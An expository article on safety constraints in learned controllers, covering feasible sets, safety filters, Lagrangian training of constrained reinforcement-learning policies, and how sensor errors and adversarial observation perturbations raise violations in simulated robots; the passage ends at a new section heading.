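# Inequality safety constraints and their sensitivity to disturbances in learned controllers

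## Constraints, feasible sets and disturbances in a learned controller

An inequality safety constraint is a limit that a machine must respect while it operates, such as a distance that must never fall below zero or a temperature that must never rise above a set value. Control engineers have long designed around such limits. In a learned controller, some or all of the rule that maps measurements to actions comes from data. The data may record trial and error under a reward (reinforcement learning) or the behaviour of an expert that the controller copies (imitation learning). Learning helps most with machines whose physics is hard to write down, but it loses some of the assurance of a design derived from equations. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, count verification among the field's difficulties because modern learning methods are large and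 opaque.

### The system and its disturbances

Control theory describes a machine and its surroundings in time steps, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), subject to g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0.

The state x is the list of numbers needed to predict what comes next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The action u is what the controller chooses at each step, such as how hard to brake, within the limits of the hardware. The dynamics function f turns the current state and action into the next state. The policy π is the controller itself. It computes the action from the state, u(k) = π(x(k)), or from sensor readings when the state cannot be measured directly. The function g expresses the constraint, which by convention is satisfied when g is zero or less. For a distance s that must not fall below zero, g is −s. The controller also has a task, which reinforcement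 learning expresses as a reward to maximise and control theory as a cost to minimise.

The disturbance w is any difference between what the design assumed and what happens. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses this one symbol for wind, motor wear, modelling error and sensor noise. It also observes that some choice of f and of a disturbance set will fit any recorded history. At the extreme, a model in which the next state equals the disturbance fits any history without predicting anything. The size of the disturbance therefore depends on the quality of the model as well as on the environment, and the designer has to decide how much of it to allow for. They can use a bounded set W of possible values or a probability distribution over them. The simplest option is to set w to zero and work with the nominal model.

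The policy is often learned from data, and sometimes the model is. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the model f as the sum of a part known beforehand and a part to learn from measurements, and they treat the constraints and the task cost in the same way. The safety certificate, the function or set that separates safe states from unsafe ones, can also be learned. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys one large family of learned certificates. In a small example from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021), a simulated hovering craft with a one-dimensional state learned which actions to forbid. It failed four times in 20 episodes, and after 196 samples it had a policy that was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible.

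Each learned part has its own error, which is rarely uniform. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained a network to recognise the states from which a car can still stop in time. The learned boundary closely matched the true one over most of the range but deviated from it in regions that training had seldom visited. Such an error affects the finished system just as an outside force does, which is why Schoellig and colleagues include model error in w.

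### Hard, soft and expected-cost constraints

A hard constraint is the inequality taken at its word: g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 at every time step, with no violation allowed.

A soft constraint permits violations but penalizes them. The designer replaces the zero on the right-hand side with a non-negative slack variable ε(k) and adds to the task cost a penalty that grows with ε(k). The controller then trades off the penalty for a small violation against the reduction in task cost it allows.

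Reinforcement learning mostly uses something else, the expected-cost constraint. The designer gives every step a safety cost c(x, u) ≥ 0, for instance 1 for a step in violation and 0 otherwise, and limits the average total over a run of H steps:

maximise E[ Σ r(x(k), u(k)) ] subject to E[ Σ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ d,

where both sums run from k = 0 to H − 1, r is the reward, d is the budget, and E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce. The whole arrangement bears the name constrained Markov decision process, a Markov decision process being a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends, up to chance, only on the present state and action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1999 book by Altman and explain its popularity by a convenience. The total safety cost has the same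 mathematical form as the total reward, so an algorithm can add the two together with a weight and train on the result with the tools it already has.

A budget on average cost does little to limit the cost of any single run. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy can meet the budget by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. A budget of 25 is usual in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated test tasks. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step in violation adds 1 to the cost. A policy that stays safe in 39 runs out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth in violation has an average cost of exactly 25, so it meets the budget. No policy that meets the budget can have such runs more often than this, because costs are never negative. A high-probability guarantee does not necessarily solve the problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement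 Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects during training meets the budget, but it states that the budget applies to the expected cost, with no guarantee for each realised run.

In theory, setting the cost budget d to zero rules out violations except with probability zero, because costs cannot be negative and their average must be zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets d to zero and argues that a positive budget confuses the problem statement with a tuning parameter of the algorithm. Most earlier work kept the budget positive.

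Authors label constraints differently, which can mislead readers. Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety. At the lowest, which includes both slack variables and expected-cost limits, the design only encourages constraint satisfaction. At the middle level, constraints must hold with a stated probability, and the highest level consists of hard constraints. In the 2024 survey of learned barrier functions, "hard" refers only to methods that override the agent's actions during training. Because of these differences, it helps to check the formula behind a claim that a method "enforces hard constraints."

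### A car in front of a wall

A hard constraint may be impossible to satisfy. For example, suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance s to the wall and its speed v, its action is how hard it brakes, and the constraint is −s ≤ 0. If the brakes and tyres can produce a deceleration of at most a, full braking reduces the speed steadily to zero in v/a seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) metres before stopping. At 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 metres.

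If the car is instead 9 metres from the wall at the same speed, the inequality holds with 9 metres to spare. But even under full braking, the car hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later at a little over 3 m/s. An alarm triggered only by a violation of the constraint would stay silent throughout those 1.4 seconds.

The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the inequality now, which for the car means s ≥ 0. The feasible set contains every state from which some allowed sequence of actions keeps the inequality satisfied forever, which for the car means s ≥ v²/(2a). At 9 metres and 10 m/s, the car is in the constraint set but outside the feasible set. Doubling the speed to 20 m/s moves the edge of the feasible set from 10 metres to 40, because the minimum distance grows with the square of the speed.

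The feasible set has many names. Hsu and colleagues call it the "maximal safe set", Massiani and colleagues the "viability kernel", and Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the "maximum endlessly feasible region". Confusingly, Hao and colleagues call the constraint set the "safe set".

Yang and colleagues simulated this same braking task, with brakes twice as strong (10 m/s²), ten time steps per second and a reward that penalises braking. One of their controllers planned a few steps ahead and required the distance to stay non-negative only over those steps. With a short look-ahead, it crashed even from some states inside the feasible set. At 10 m/s, a two-step look-ahead covers 0.2 seconds, or 2 metres, but stopping takes 5 metres. Because braking reduces the reward, the controller delays it until the wall is within the look-ahead,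 when no action can prevent a crash. With a ten-step look-ahead, it stayed safe from nearly all of the feasible set.

They also trained a neural-network policy on the task by reinforcement learning. After 10 training iterations, it crashed from high-speed starts that a better policy could have survived. After 10,000, it nearly matched the long-sighted planner. A state's membership in the feasible set therefore means only that some policy can keep the car safe from there, not necessarily the one controlling it.

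Hao and colleagues found the same on a similar braking task, where they compared their method with four established ones that work with expected costs, using 15 starting states. Three of the four produced policies that failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. The fourth stopped in time from all of them, but its task cost averaged 39% above the optimum, compared with about 1% for the new method.

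### Invariant sets and safety filters

Nobody can simulate infinitely many steps to check that a system satisfies its constraints for ever, but a designer can check invariance instead. A set is invariant under a policy if the controlled system never leaves it once inside. To prove this, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set. If the designer has not yet fixed the policy, the corresponding property is control invariance, which means that at every state in the set, some allowed action keeps the next state in the set. The feasible set is the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set.

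For the car, the spare distance s − v²/(2a) is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. While full braking slows the car from v to v′, the car covers (v² − v′²)/(2a) metres and its remaining stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, so the spare distance stays constant. If it was zero or more at the start, it is still zero or more when the car stops, so full braking makes the feasible set invariant. Any gentler braking uses up some of the spare distance.

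Small invariant sets are easy to find; the set of all parked cars is one. Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe but that customers may return it. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap to merge into. It is harder to find an invariant set large enough to be useful, and harder still to find one that stays invariant under every disturbance in W, as the robust definition requires.

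A safety filter is a module between the policy and the machine that checks each proposed action. If the action keeps the state inside a suitable invariant set, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safe action, usually the closest it can find. Some filters describe the set with a barrier function, which limits how fast the state may approach the boundary. Predictive safety filters instead search for a safe plan several steps long. Hsu and colleagues show that with an ideal filter, the policy can pursue its task without accounting for safety.

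But the filter's check relies on a model. The edge of the car's feasible set, s = v²/(2a), depends on a, whose value the designer has to supply. Suppose the designer used 5 m/s², but rain has reduced a to 4 m/s². The car then needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, rather than the 10 metres the filter calculates. If it is 11 metres from the wall at that speed, it can no longer avoid a collision, even though the filter calculates that it has a metre to spare.

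The discrepancy can also come from how the stopping distance is calculated. For a car travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it at 10 m/s², the formula gives 5 metres. A simulation gives 5.5 metres if, like the one by Yang and colleagues, it moves the car through each tenth of a second at the speed it had when that tenth began. Moving a controller from one description to the other would therefore introduce a disturbance of half a metre, even with the same car.

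In both cases the controller may satisfy the hard constraint at every step of its own model. The open questions are how such a controller responds to a disturbance that the model left out, and whether the resulting violations come from the hard inequality itself or from using it without a margin or a way to recover.

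## Why maximising reward places a controller at the limit of its constraint

In optimisation, an inequality constraint is active when the best solution satisfies it with equality. If a delivery robot has a speed limit of 1.5 m/s and a reward that rises with speed, its best permitted speed is exactly 1.5 m/s, because at any lower speed it could increase its reward by going faster while still obeying the limit. If the reward instead peaks at 1.2 m/s, perhaps because fast driving drains the battery, the best speed is 1.2 m/s with or without the limit, so the constraint is inactive.

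Whether a controller operates at its limit therefore depends on both the reward and the constraint. Designers mostly add safety constraints when they expect the most rewarding behaviour to be unsafe, so in safety problems the constraint is usually active.

### Tempting policies and the mixing argument

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, worked this out for expected-cost constraints. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost is at most the budget d. The optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest expected reward, and a tempting policy has a higher expected reward than the optimal one. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because no feasible policy has a higher expected reward than the optimal one. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy.

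In both of their simulated tasks, which are typical, a robot can earn more reward by breaking a constraint. In one, it earns reward for running fast between two boundary lines and incurs a cost if it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. In the other, it earns reward for following a circle wider than the region it may use.

Liu and colleagues proved that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly d (their Lemma 2). Their proof by contradiction starts by supposing that the optimal policy has reward R and a cost C below d.

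1. Take any tempting policy. Its reward R′ is higher than R, and its cost C′ is higher than d.
2. Compute the weight α = (d − C)/(C′ − C), which lies between 0 and 1 because d lies between C and C′.
3. At the start of each run, choose at random: with probability α, follow the tempting policy for the whole run, and otherwise follow the supposedly optimal one.
4. The expected cost of this mixture is αC′ + (1 − α)C = d, so the mixture is feasible.
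5. Its expected reward is αR′ + (1 − α)R, which is more than R.

The mixture is feasible and earns more than the supposed optimum, which is impossible. The optimal policy therefore has no unused budget.

For example, suppose a safe policy earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 1 in every episode (a single run of the task), a tempting policy earns 10 at a cost of 5, and the budget is 2. The weight on the tempting policy is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/4, so it is used in a quarter of episodes, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 2. Using it more often would exceed the budget, and using it less often would reduce the average reward.

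But three quarters of the episodes have a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 5, two and a half times the budget. This happens without any disturbance, under an optimal policy that meets its constraint. Liu and colleagues note that the equality holds only in expectation.

Trained policies show a similar spread. *Saute RL* (2022) reports safety costs during training on a simulated driving task. With constrained policy optimisation, an established method that constrains expected cost, the average was 16.75 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 53 or more, and one in a hundred about 73 or more. The spread need not come from a mixture of two policies, since some starting layouts may be harder than others. The paper's method, which adds the remaining budget to the state, averaged 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost.

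The proof requires the mixed policy to store its initial random choice for the whole run, whereas an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the class of policies by giving each one a small memory. If policies cannot be mixed, the best permitted one in the example is the safe policy, which leaves half the budget unused.

Liu and colleagues argue that the enlargement is often unnecessary. In most environments, they say, the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly d. This falls short of a proof, because that policy need not be the one with the highest reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the proof for problems with finitely many states and actions and with totals that give less weight to later steps. It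 describes each policy by the share of time, weighted in the same way, that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Any blend of two such descriptions also describes an ordinary policy that randomises its actions, and both reward and cost are linear in the description. The mixing argument then works for policies without memory, provided that at least one policy is feasible and no policy with the highest unconstrained reward is feasible.

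The result is weaker for neural networks, because blending the weights of two networks does not blend their behaviour. The theorem therefore applies only if the network can represent an optimal policy.

### Why violations recur under a hard constraint

A controller that satisfies a hard constraint perfectly in its own model can still break it on many steps. The simplest case is a system with one state:

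x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), subject to x ≤ 1,

with a reward that rises with x. Suppose the controller uses the nominal model, in which w is zero, and that its action can be as large as necessary. At every step, the highest reward the model permits is at x = 1, so the controller chooses u(k) = 1 − x(k). Substituting this into the true dynamics gives

x(k+1) = 1 + w(k).

The controller violates its hard constraint whenever the noise w(k) is positive. If the noise is symmetric about zero and never exactly zero, this happens on half of all steps on average. If the noise is also independent from step to step, the chance of ten steps in a row without a violation is 1 in 1,024.

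The size of the noise determines how deep the violations are, but not how often they occur. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the average depth of a violation is about 0.8σ. If x is a distance, noise of 10 centimetres gives violations that average about 8 centimetres, and noise of 0.1 millimetres gives violations that average about 0.08 millimetres. A log that only counts violations would not show this difference, which matters a great deal if the limit is a wall and hardly at all if the limit already includes some clearance.

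Symmetric sensor error has a similar effect. The controller corrects for a position slightly different from the true one, so half the time the next state is again above 1. A constant model error is worse, because if w is always 0.01, the state is 1.01 at every step and the constraint never holds.

This controller also recovers as fast as possible, returning the state to its target in a single step after each violation. The next disturbance is then as likely as the last to push the state over the limit, so fast recovery shortens violations but does not make them less frequent. To make them less frequent, the controller has to aim below 1, by a margin that depends on the disturbance.

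Reinforcement learning can produce such a margin without anyone designing it, if the noise is present during training and violations count towards a budget. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the budget allows 25 violations in 1,000 steps, and the controller keeps to one target. The highest target within the budget is about 0.80. The budget constraint is still active at this target, so the controller has no reserve for conditions that training did not include. If the noise doubles after training, the same controller violates the limit about 164 times in 1,000 steps.

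In the one-state system, later steps can reverse every violation, but they cannot reverse a car's single collision with a wall. If the reward favours arriving early, the car maximises it by keeping its speed until it reaches the edge of the feasible set and then braking fully. In the earlier example, where the car travels at 10 m/s and rain weakens its brakes, it would then hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

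### How training approaches the limit

Many methods reach the limit by putting a price on cost. They train the policy to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

where the price λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of policy training, they adjust the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (expected cost − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Once training has settled, a positive multiplier indicates an active constraint, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, and a multiplier of zero indicates that the policy would have stayed within the budget anyway.

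The example with rewards of 6 and 10 shows why this procedure can fail to settle. Leaving out a term that is the same for both, the safe policy is worth 6 − λ and the tempting policy 10 − 5λ, so the tempting policy is worth more until λ exceeds 1. Suppose that training finds the better of the two each time and that η is 0.1. Each round with the tempting policy raises λ by 0.3, and each round with the safe policy lowers it by 0.1. λ therefore oscillates around 1, and in the long run one round in four produces the tempting policy. The average cost over training is 2, exactly the budget, but each round's policy has a cost of either 1 or 5. If training stops on a round that produces the tempting policy, the resulting controller incurs a cost of 5 in every episode.

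Neural networks change more gradually than this, but that causes a delay. The penalty weight depends on accumulated past violations, so it is still low when the policy first exceeds the limit and stays high for some time after the policy is back under it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as integral control, a standard scheme that makes corrections in proportion to the sum of past errors and is prone to overshoot. The paper adds two more standard terms, which respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. This improved on earlier results in Safety Gym, a set of simulated test tasks.

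The improvement may not be general. In the experiments of *Saute RL*, the three-term version performed about as well as an ordinary multiplier method, even after considerable tuning, and none of the multiplier methods converged on one robot-arm task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also treats training as a control loop, and adds an estimate of everything that disturbs the constrained quantity. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. These methods oscillate more, partly because the network that sets the multipliers can spread a high value from a hazard to the safe states around it.

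Another problem is that the training objective is linear in the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ is therefore either zero or the largest value allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and avoid it with an objective whose solution requires a short numerical search. Their policies met the average-cost budget in all six settings they report.

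### Using the shape of the constraint

A multiplier method applies the same multiplier wherever the policy is, but the effect of a given correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the network's weights. A strong correction overshoots where the cost is very sensitive, and a weak one restores safety slowly where it is insensitive. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses this sensitivity directly.

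Let g be the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, and let ∇g be its gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which the cost rises fastest. If the cost changes linearly, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO builds this into training by replacing the price λ with

λ + α × max(g, 0)/‖∇g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the violation to correct. This α is unrelated to the weight in the mixing argument. The extra term acts at once, without waiting for λ to rise, and it vanishes as soon as the policy is within budget.

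Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, with a budget of 25 and five training runs per task. Each run lasted 500 epochs (rounds of data collection and training). They counted violations and measured how many epochs a policy took to return to the budget after exceeding it. PPO-Lag, the main comparison here, is a widely used multiplier method.

| Task | Final cost, CSPO | Epochs to recover, CSPO | Epochs to recover, PPO-Lag | Violations, CSPO | Violations, PPO-Lag |
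|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.7 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 66 | 112 |
| PointButton | 24.4 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 104 | 83 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 117 | 141 |
| CarButton | 23.4 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 116 | 214 |
| Ant | 24.5 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 123 | 122 |
| Humanoid | 18.0 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 101 | 140 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.5 | 8.2 | 26.3 | 40 | 110 |
| Hopper | 7.1 | 2.3 | 20.7 | 13 | 83 |
| Swimmer | 4.8 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 20 | 28 |

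CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag on every task, but APPO, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. The table shows almost equal counts for CSPO and PPO-Lag on Ant, and a higher count for CSPO on PointButton. This resembles the one-state system, where quick recovery shortened violations without preventing the next one, although a violation here means that the policy exceeds its budget during training, not that the machine crosses a physical limit.

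CSPO was also not designed to move the policy away from the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the constrained problem keeps the same solutions, because the extra term is zero for every feasible policy. On five of the nine tasks, the final cost was within 2 of the budget. The method also needs a good estimate of the gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly. The best α differs between tasks, and Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

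Fan and colleagues go further and steer the policy towards the limit from both sides. One part of their update increases the reward while leaving the cost unchanged to a first approximation. The other part lowers the cost if the policy is over budget and raises it if the policy is under. They justify raising the cost by showing that, where reward and cost increase together, a policy can gain reward by using part of its unused budget. On the one navigation task they tested, their method earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO, which had settled well below the budget.

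A method that counts a smaller distance from the limit as better performance is reasonable if the simulation is accurate and the budget already includes whatever safety margin the designer wants. If the real machine differs from the simulation, the method has already converted into reward the unused budget that would have absorbed the difference.

### When a controller stays away from the limit

The argument fails if the constraint is inactive. In the example, raising the budget from 2 to 5 makes the tempting policy feasible, so the constraint no longer affects which policy is optimal. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough for such problems, since the most rewarding policy is already safe.

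A constraint can also be inactive because the reward peaks before the state reaches the limit. Suppose the reward in the one-state system is highest at x = 0.6. The controller aims for that state, and only a disturbance above 0.4 causes a violation. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, that happens on about three in 100,000 steps. If the reward instead peaks at 0.99, the constraint is still inactive, but the controller violates it on about 46% of steps. The violation rate depends on the distance from the peak to the limit relative to the size of the disturbance.

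Lemma 2 still holds when the budget is zero, but it doesn't determine where the machine operates. A car that always stops a centimetre from the wall and one that always stops ten metres away both have zero cost. If stopping closer earns more reward, the optimal policy stops a centimetre from the wall or closer.

Finally, training may stop short of the optimum. Liu and colleagues used a multiplier method to train policies on six tasks with a cost limit of 5. Without disturbances, the average costs were 0.0, 0.16, 1.3, 1.32, 4.47 and 4.55, so four of the six policies stayed far below the limit. In the CSPO experiments, the HalfCheetah policy finished with a return of about 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while another method, FOCOPS, reached a return of about 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, which was also within the limit.

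In practice, though, a higher cost does not always come with more reward. On Hopper, CSPO finished with a cost of 7.1 and a higher reward than several methods with costs between 21 and 25. The theorems describe the optimal policy, which training may not find.

Unused budget is an average over undisturbed runs and does not measure how close the machine came to its limit during them, so it is not the same as a margin. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained had unused budget, yet small errors in their sensor readings pushed their costs far above the limit.

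## How much small perturbations raise violations in trained policies

In 2022, Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how policies trained under a safety budget respond to errors in their observations. They used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and the two tasks from the previous section (running between boundary lines and following a circle). For each of the six combinations of robot and task, they trained policies from five random seeds with the three-term multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues. They ran every trained policy for 50 episodes under each kind of perturbation.

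### Random and chosen errors of the same size

At every time step, Liu and colleagues changed each number in the policy's observation by at most ε, without changing the robot's true state. They set ε to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. Some changes were random, and they chose others within the same bound to raise the expected cost or the expected reward. Each step outside the boundaries adds 1 to the cost, as does each step above the speed limit in the running task. The cost budget was 5 per episode. The table gives the average cost per episode.

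| Task | Steps per episode | No errors | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise cost | Errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

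On all six tasks, the average cost was within the budget without errors, but deliberately chosen errors pushed it far over. On Car-Run, it rose from 0.16 to about 184. Random errors alone raised the cost to roughly three to six times the budget for the car and the drone, but hardly changed it for the ant.

Testing with random noise is a poor way to estimate the worst case. On Car-Run, adversarially chosen errors caused 11 times as much constraint violation as random errors of the same size. The ratio was as high as 54 on Ant-Run and less than 2 on Drone-Circle.

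Errors chosen to raise reward usually did at least as much damage as errors chosen to raise cost. This follows from the earlier argument about tempting policies. The optimal policy already earns the most reward the budget permits, so an error that makes the robot earn more must take it over budget. Errors chosen to lower reward had the opposite effect. On the four tasks where Liu and colleagues report them, average cost never exceeded 1.2, and on Car-Run it fell to zero.

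The chosen errors may not be the worst possible, because the search for them relies on learned estimates of future cost and reward. On Drone-Circle, an error chosen for neither purpose produced a cost of 42, well above both figures in the table.

### What the cost counts

The cost of 184 counts the steps in violation, not how serious each violation is. In the running task, the reward is mainly the distance the robot covers towards a target. The chosen errors raised the cost more than a thousandfold but raised the car's reward by only 11%, from 561 to 625, so the car probably drove about 11% faster. If the speed limit was the only constraint it broke, the car was over the limit on 184 of 200 steps, perhaps by about a tenth.

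Costs can also understate harm. These simulations continue after a violation, so a car that drifts over a boundary line can keep adding to its cost for the rest of the episode. If the boundary were a wall, the car would crash at the first violation and the run would end with a cost of only 1.

The size of the errors is also hard to translate into physical terms, because the same ε applies to every number in the observation, whatever quantity it stands for. An error of 0.05 may be trivial for one sensor and unrealistic for another.

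### What the bound implies about distance

Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on the added cost. If the observation is wrong in only one state, then

added cost ≤ 2Lε × (pC + γC/(1 − γ)).

Here L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, so a smooth policy has a small L. C is the highest possible cost of one step, and p is the probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step under the most dangerous action. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The bound has three parts:

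1. An error of size ε shifts the action probabilities by at most Lε. Some actions gain this much probability and others lose it, which gives the factor 2.
2. The shifted action can add cost immediately only if an unsafe state is within reach. This contributes at most pC.
3. The shifted action can also lead to a different next state. The cost from there on is at most γC/(1 − γ), which is what the robot would incur if every later step were unsafe.

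With γ = 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, distance from unsafe states barely changes the bound. They conclude that a safe policy should keep its distance because p is zero far from any unsafe state, but the second part is at most C, while the third is 199C. With C = 1 and Lε = 0.01, the bound is 4.00 when an unsafe state is one step away and 3.98 when none is within reach.

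In practice, distance should matter more than this, because it gives the controller time to correct a mistake. A robot ten metres from a wall that takes one wrong action can usually recover on the next step. The bound doesn't account for recovery, because it must also cover the case where a single wrong action makes every later step unsafe.

For errors throughout an episode, the bound becomes

total cost ≤ d + 2LεC × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ)),

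where d is the budget and p is now the highest value over all states. With γ = 0.995 and C = 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200. The bound exceeds 200 once Lε is above about 0.0012, so it is informative only for policies that hardly react to the error at all. Liu and colleagues call it tight because it reduces to the budget when L or ε is zero, but that says nothing about its accuracy for the errors they tested.

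The experiments are better evidence that distance and smoothness both help. FOCOPS and CVPO are two other methods for expected-cost constraints. On Car-Run, the highest cost under chosen errors was 27 for policies trained with FOCOPS and 23 for those trained with CVPO, compared with 184 for the multiplier method. Both earned less reward without errors (509 and 530, against 561), which suggests that they drove further below the speed limit.

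Training a policy to respond smoothly to errors could reduce violations without much loss of speed. On Car-Run, a policy trained with a penalty on how much chosen errors changed its action probabilities earned a reward of 552, with a constraint cost of about 3. The same penalty failed on Car-Circle, where the cost stayed around 90.

### Training with the errors present

Liu and colleagues propose adversarial training as a remedy, in which the policy trains on observations that already contain the chosen errors. They increased ε gradually because strong errors at the start can prevent the policy from learning the task. A policy that meets its budget under the worst error within a bound also meets it under every other error within that bound. The method only approximates this because it has to find the worst error by search.

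The next table shows how much reward the trained policies lost, measured without errors, and their highest average cost under the two kinds of chosen error.

| Task | Reward lost, trained on cost-raising errors | Highest cost | Reward lost, trained on reward-raising errors | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 10% | 0.02 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 24% | 13.5 | 35% | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 12% | 5.3 | 15% | 1.6 |
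| Car-Circle | 40% | 9.0 | 39% | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 56% | 11.2 | 49% | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 35% | 9.0 | 34% | 5.7 |

On Car-Run, the car lost about a tenth of its reward, and its cost fell close to zero. The trade-off was much worse on Drone-Circle, where the drone lost around half its reward or more and still exceeded the budget of 5. Training on reward-raising errors kept the cost within budget on three of the six tasks, while training on cost-raising errors did so only on Car-Run. Costs were still far lower than under the original policies on every task.

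When Liu and colleagues trained with random errors instead, the car and drone policies lost far less reward, at most 4%. Their costs under random errors fell from 14–30 to 1–7. The same training did not protect Car-Run against chosen errors, under which its cost was still 184.

How much a designer should sacrifice for robustness depends on which errors are realistic. Few sensors produce the worst possible error at every step by accident. But a miscalibrated speed sensor that always reads low could have a similar effect, because its errors all push the controller in the same direction.

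### Random noise in other experiments

Sensor noise can raise violations even when training has not pushed the policy up to a safety limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports 10,000-episode tests of a policy on a navigation task with hazards. The policy was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety costs. Without noise, it exceeded a safety budget of 100 in 10.6% of episodes. Adding random noise of size 0.05 to the state raised this to 24.7%, and doubling the noise raised it to 26.0%. Some of the fragility in constrained policies may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to noisy observations.

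In the same tests, noise of 0.05 in the actions had almost no effect (10.9%). Action noise can matter more in other systems. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a simulated running robot with a recovery controller that intervenes to prevent falls. Over ten training runs, the average number of falls was 164 without action noise, 182 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 388 at 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20. The results varied widely between runs, but falls plausibly rose so sharply at 0.20 because noise of that size is comparable to the recovery actions and can cancel them.

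Training can also make a policy less sensitive to action noise. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) combined a penalty for breaking constraints with entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of action random. They found that the policy came to prefer states with many safe actions still available. A random slip in such a state is less likely to lead to a violation, so the policy gains a safety margin that nobody explicitly designed.

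The benefit of entropy regularisation did not carry over to deliberately chosen observation errors. Liu and colleagues varied its strength in another multiplier method and found no gain in robustness. On Car-Run, the strongest setting had the highest cost under chosen errors, about 168. Having many safe actions available helps against random slips, but a chosen observation error can repeatedly steer the policy towards unsafe actions.

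Rare violations are hard to measure. If a policy breaks its limit in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 250 episodes (five seeds with 50 episodes each) would show no violation 78% of the time. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calculated bounds on the probability of violation from 1,000 sampled runs. For a simulated ant trained with random noise in the dynamics, the bounds were 12% and 51%, too far apart to be much use. For an ant whose extra training focused instead on states where safety was uncertain, the bounds were 9% and 18%.

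### A different patient

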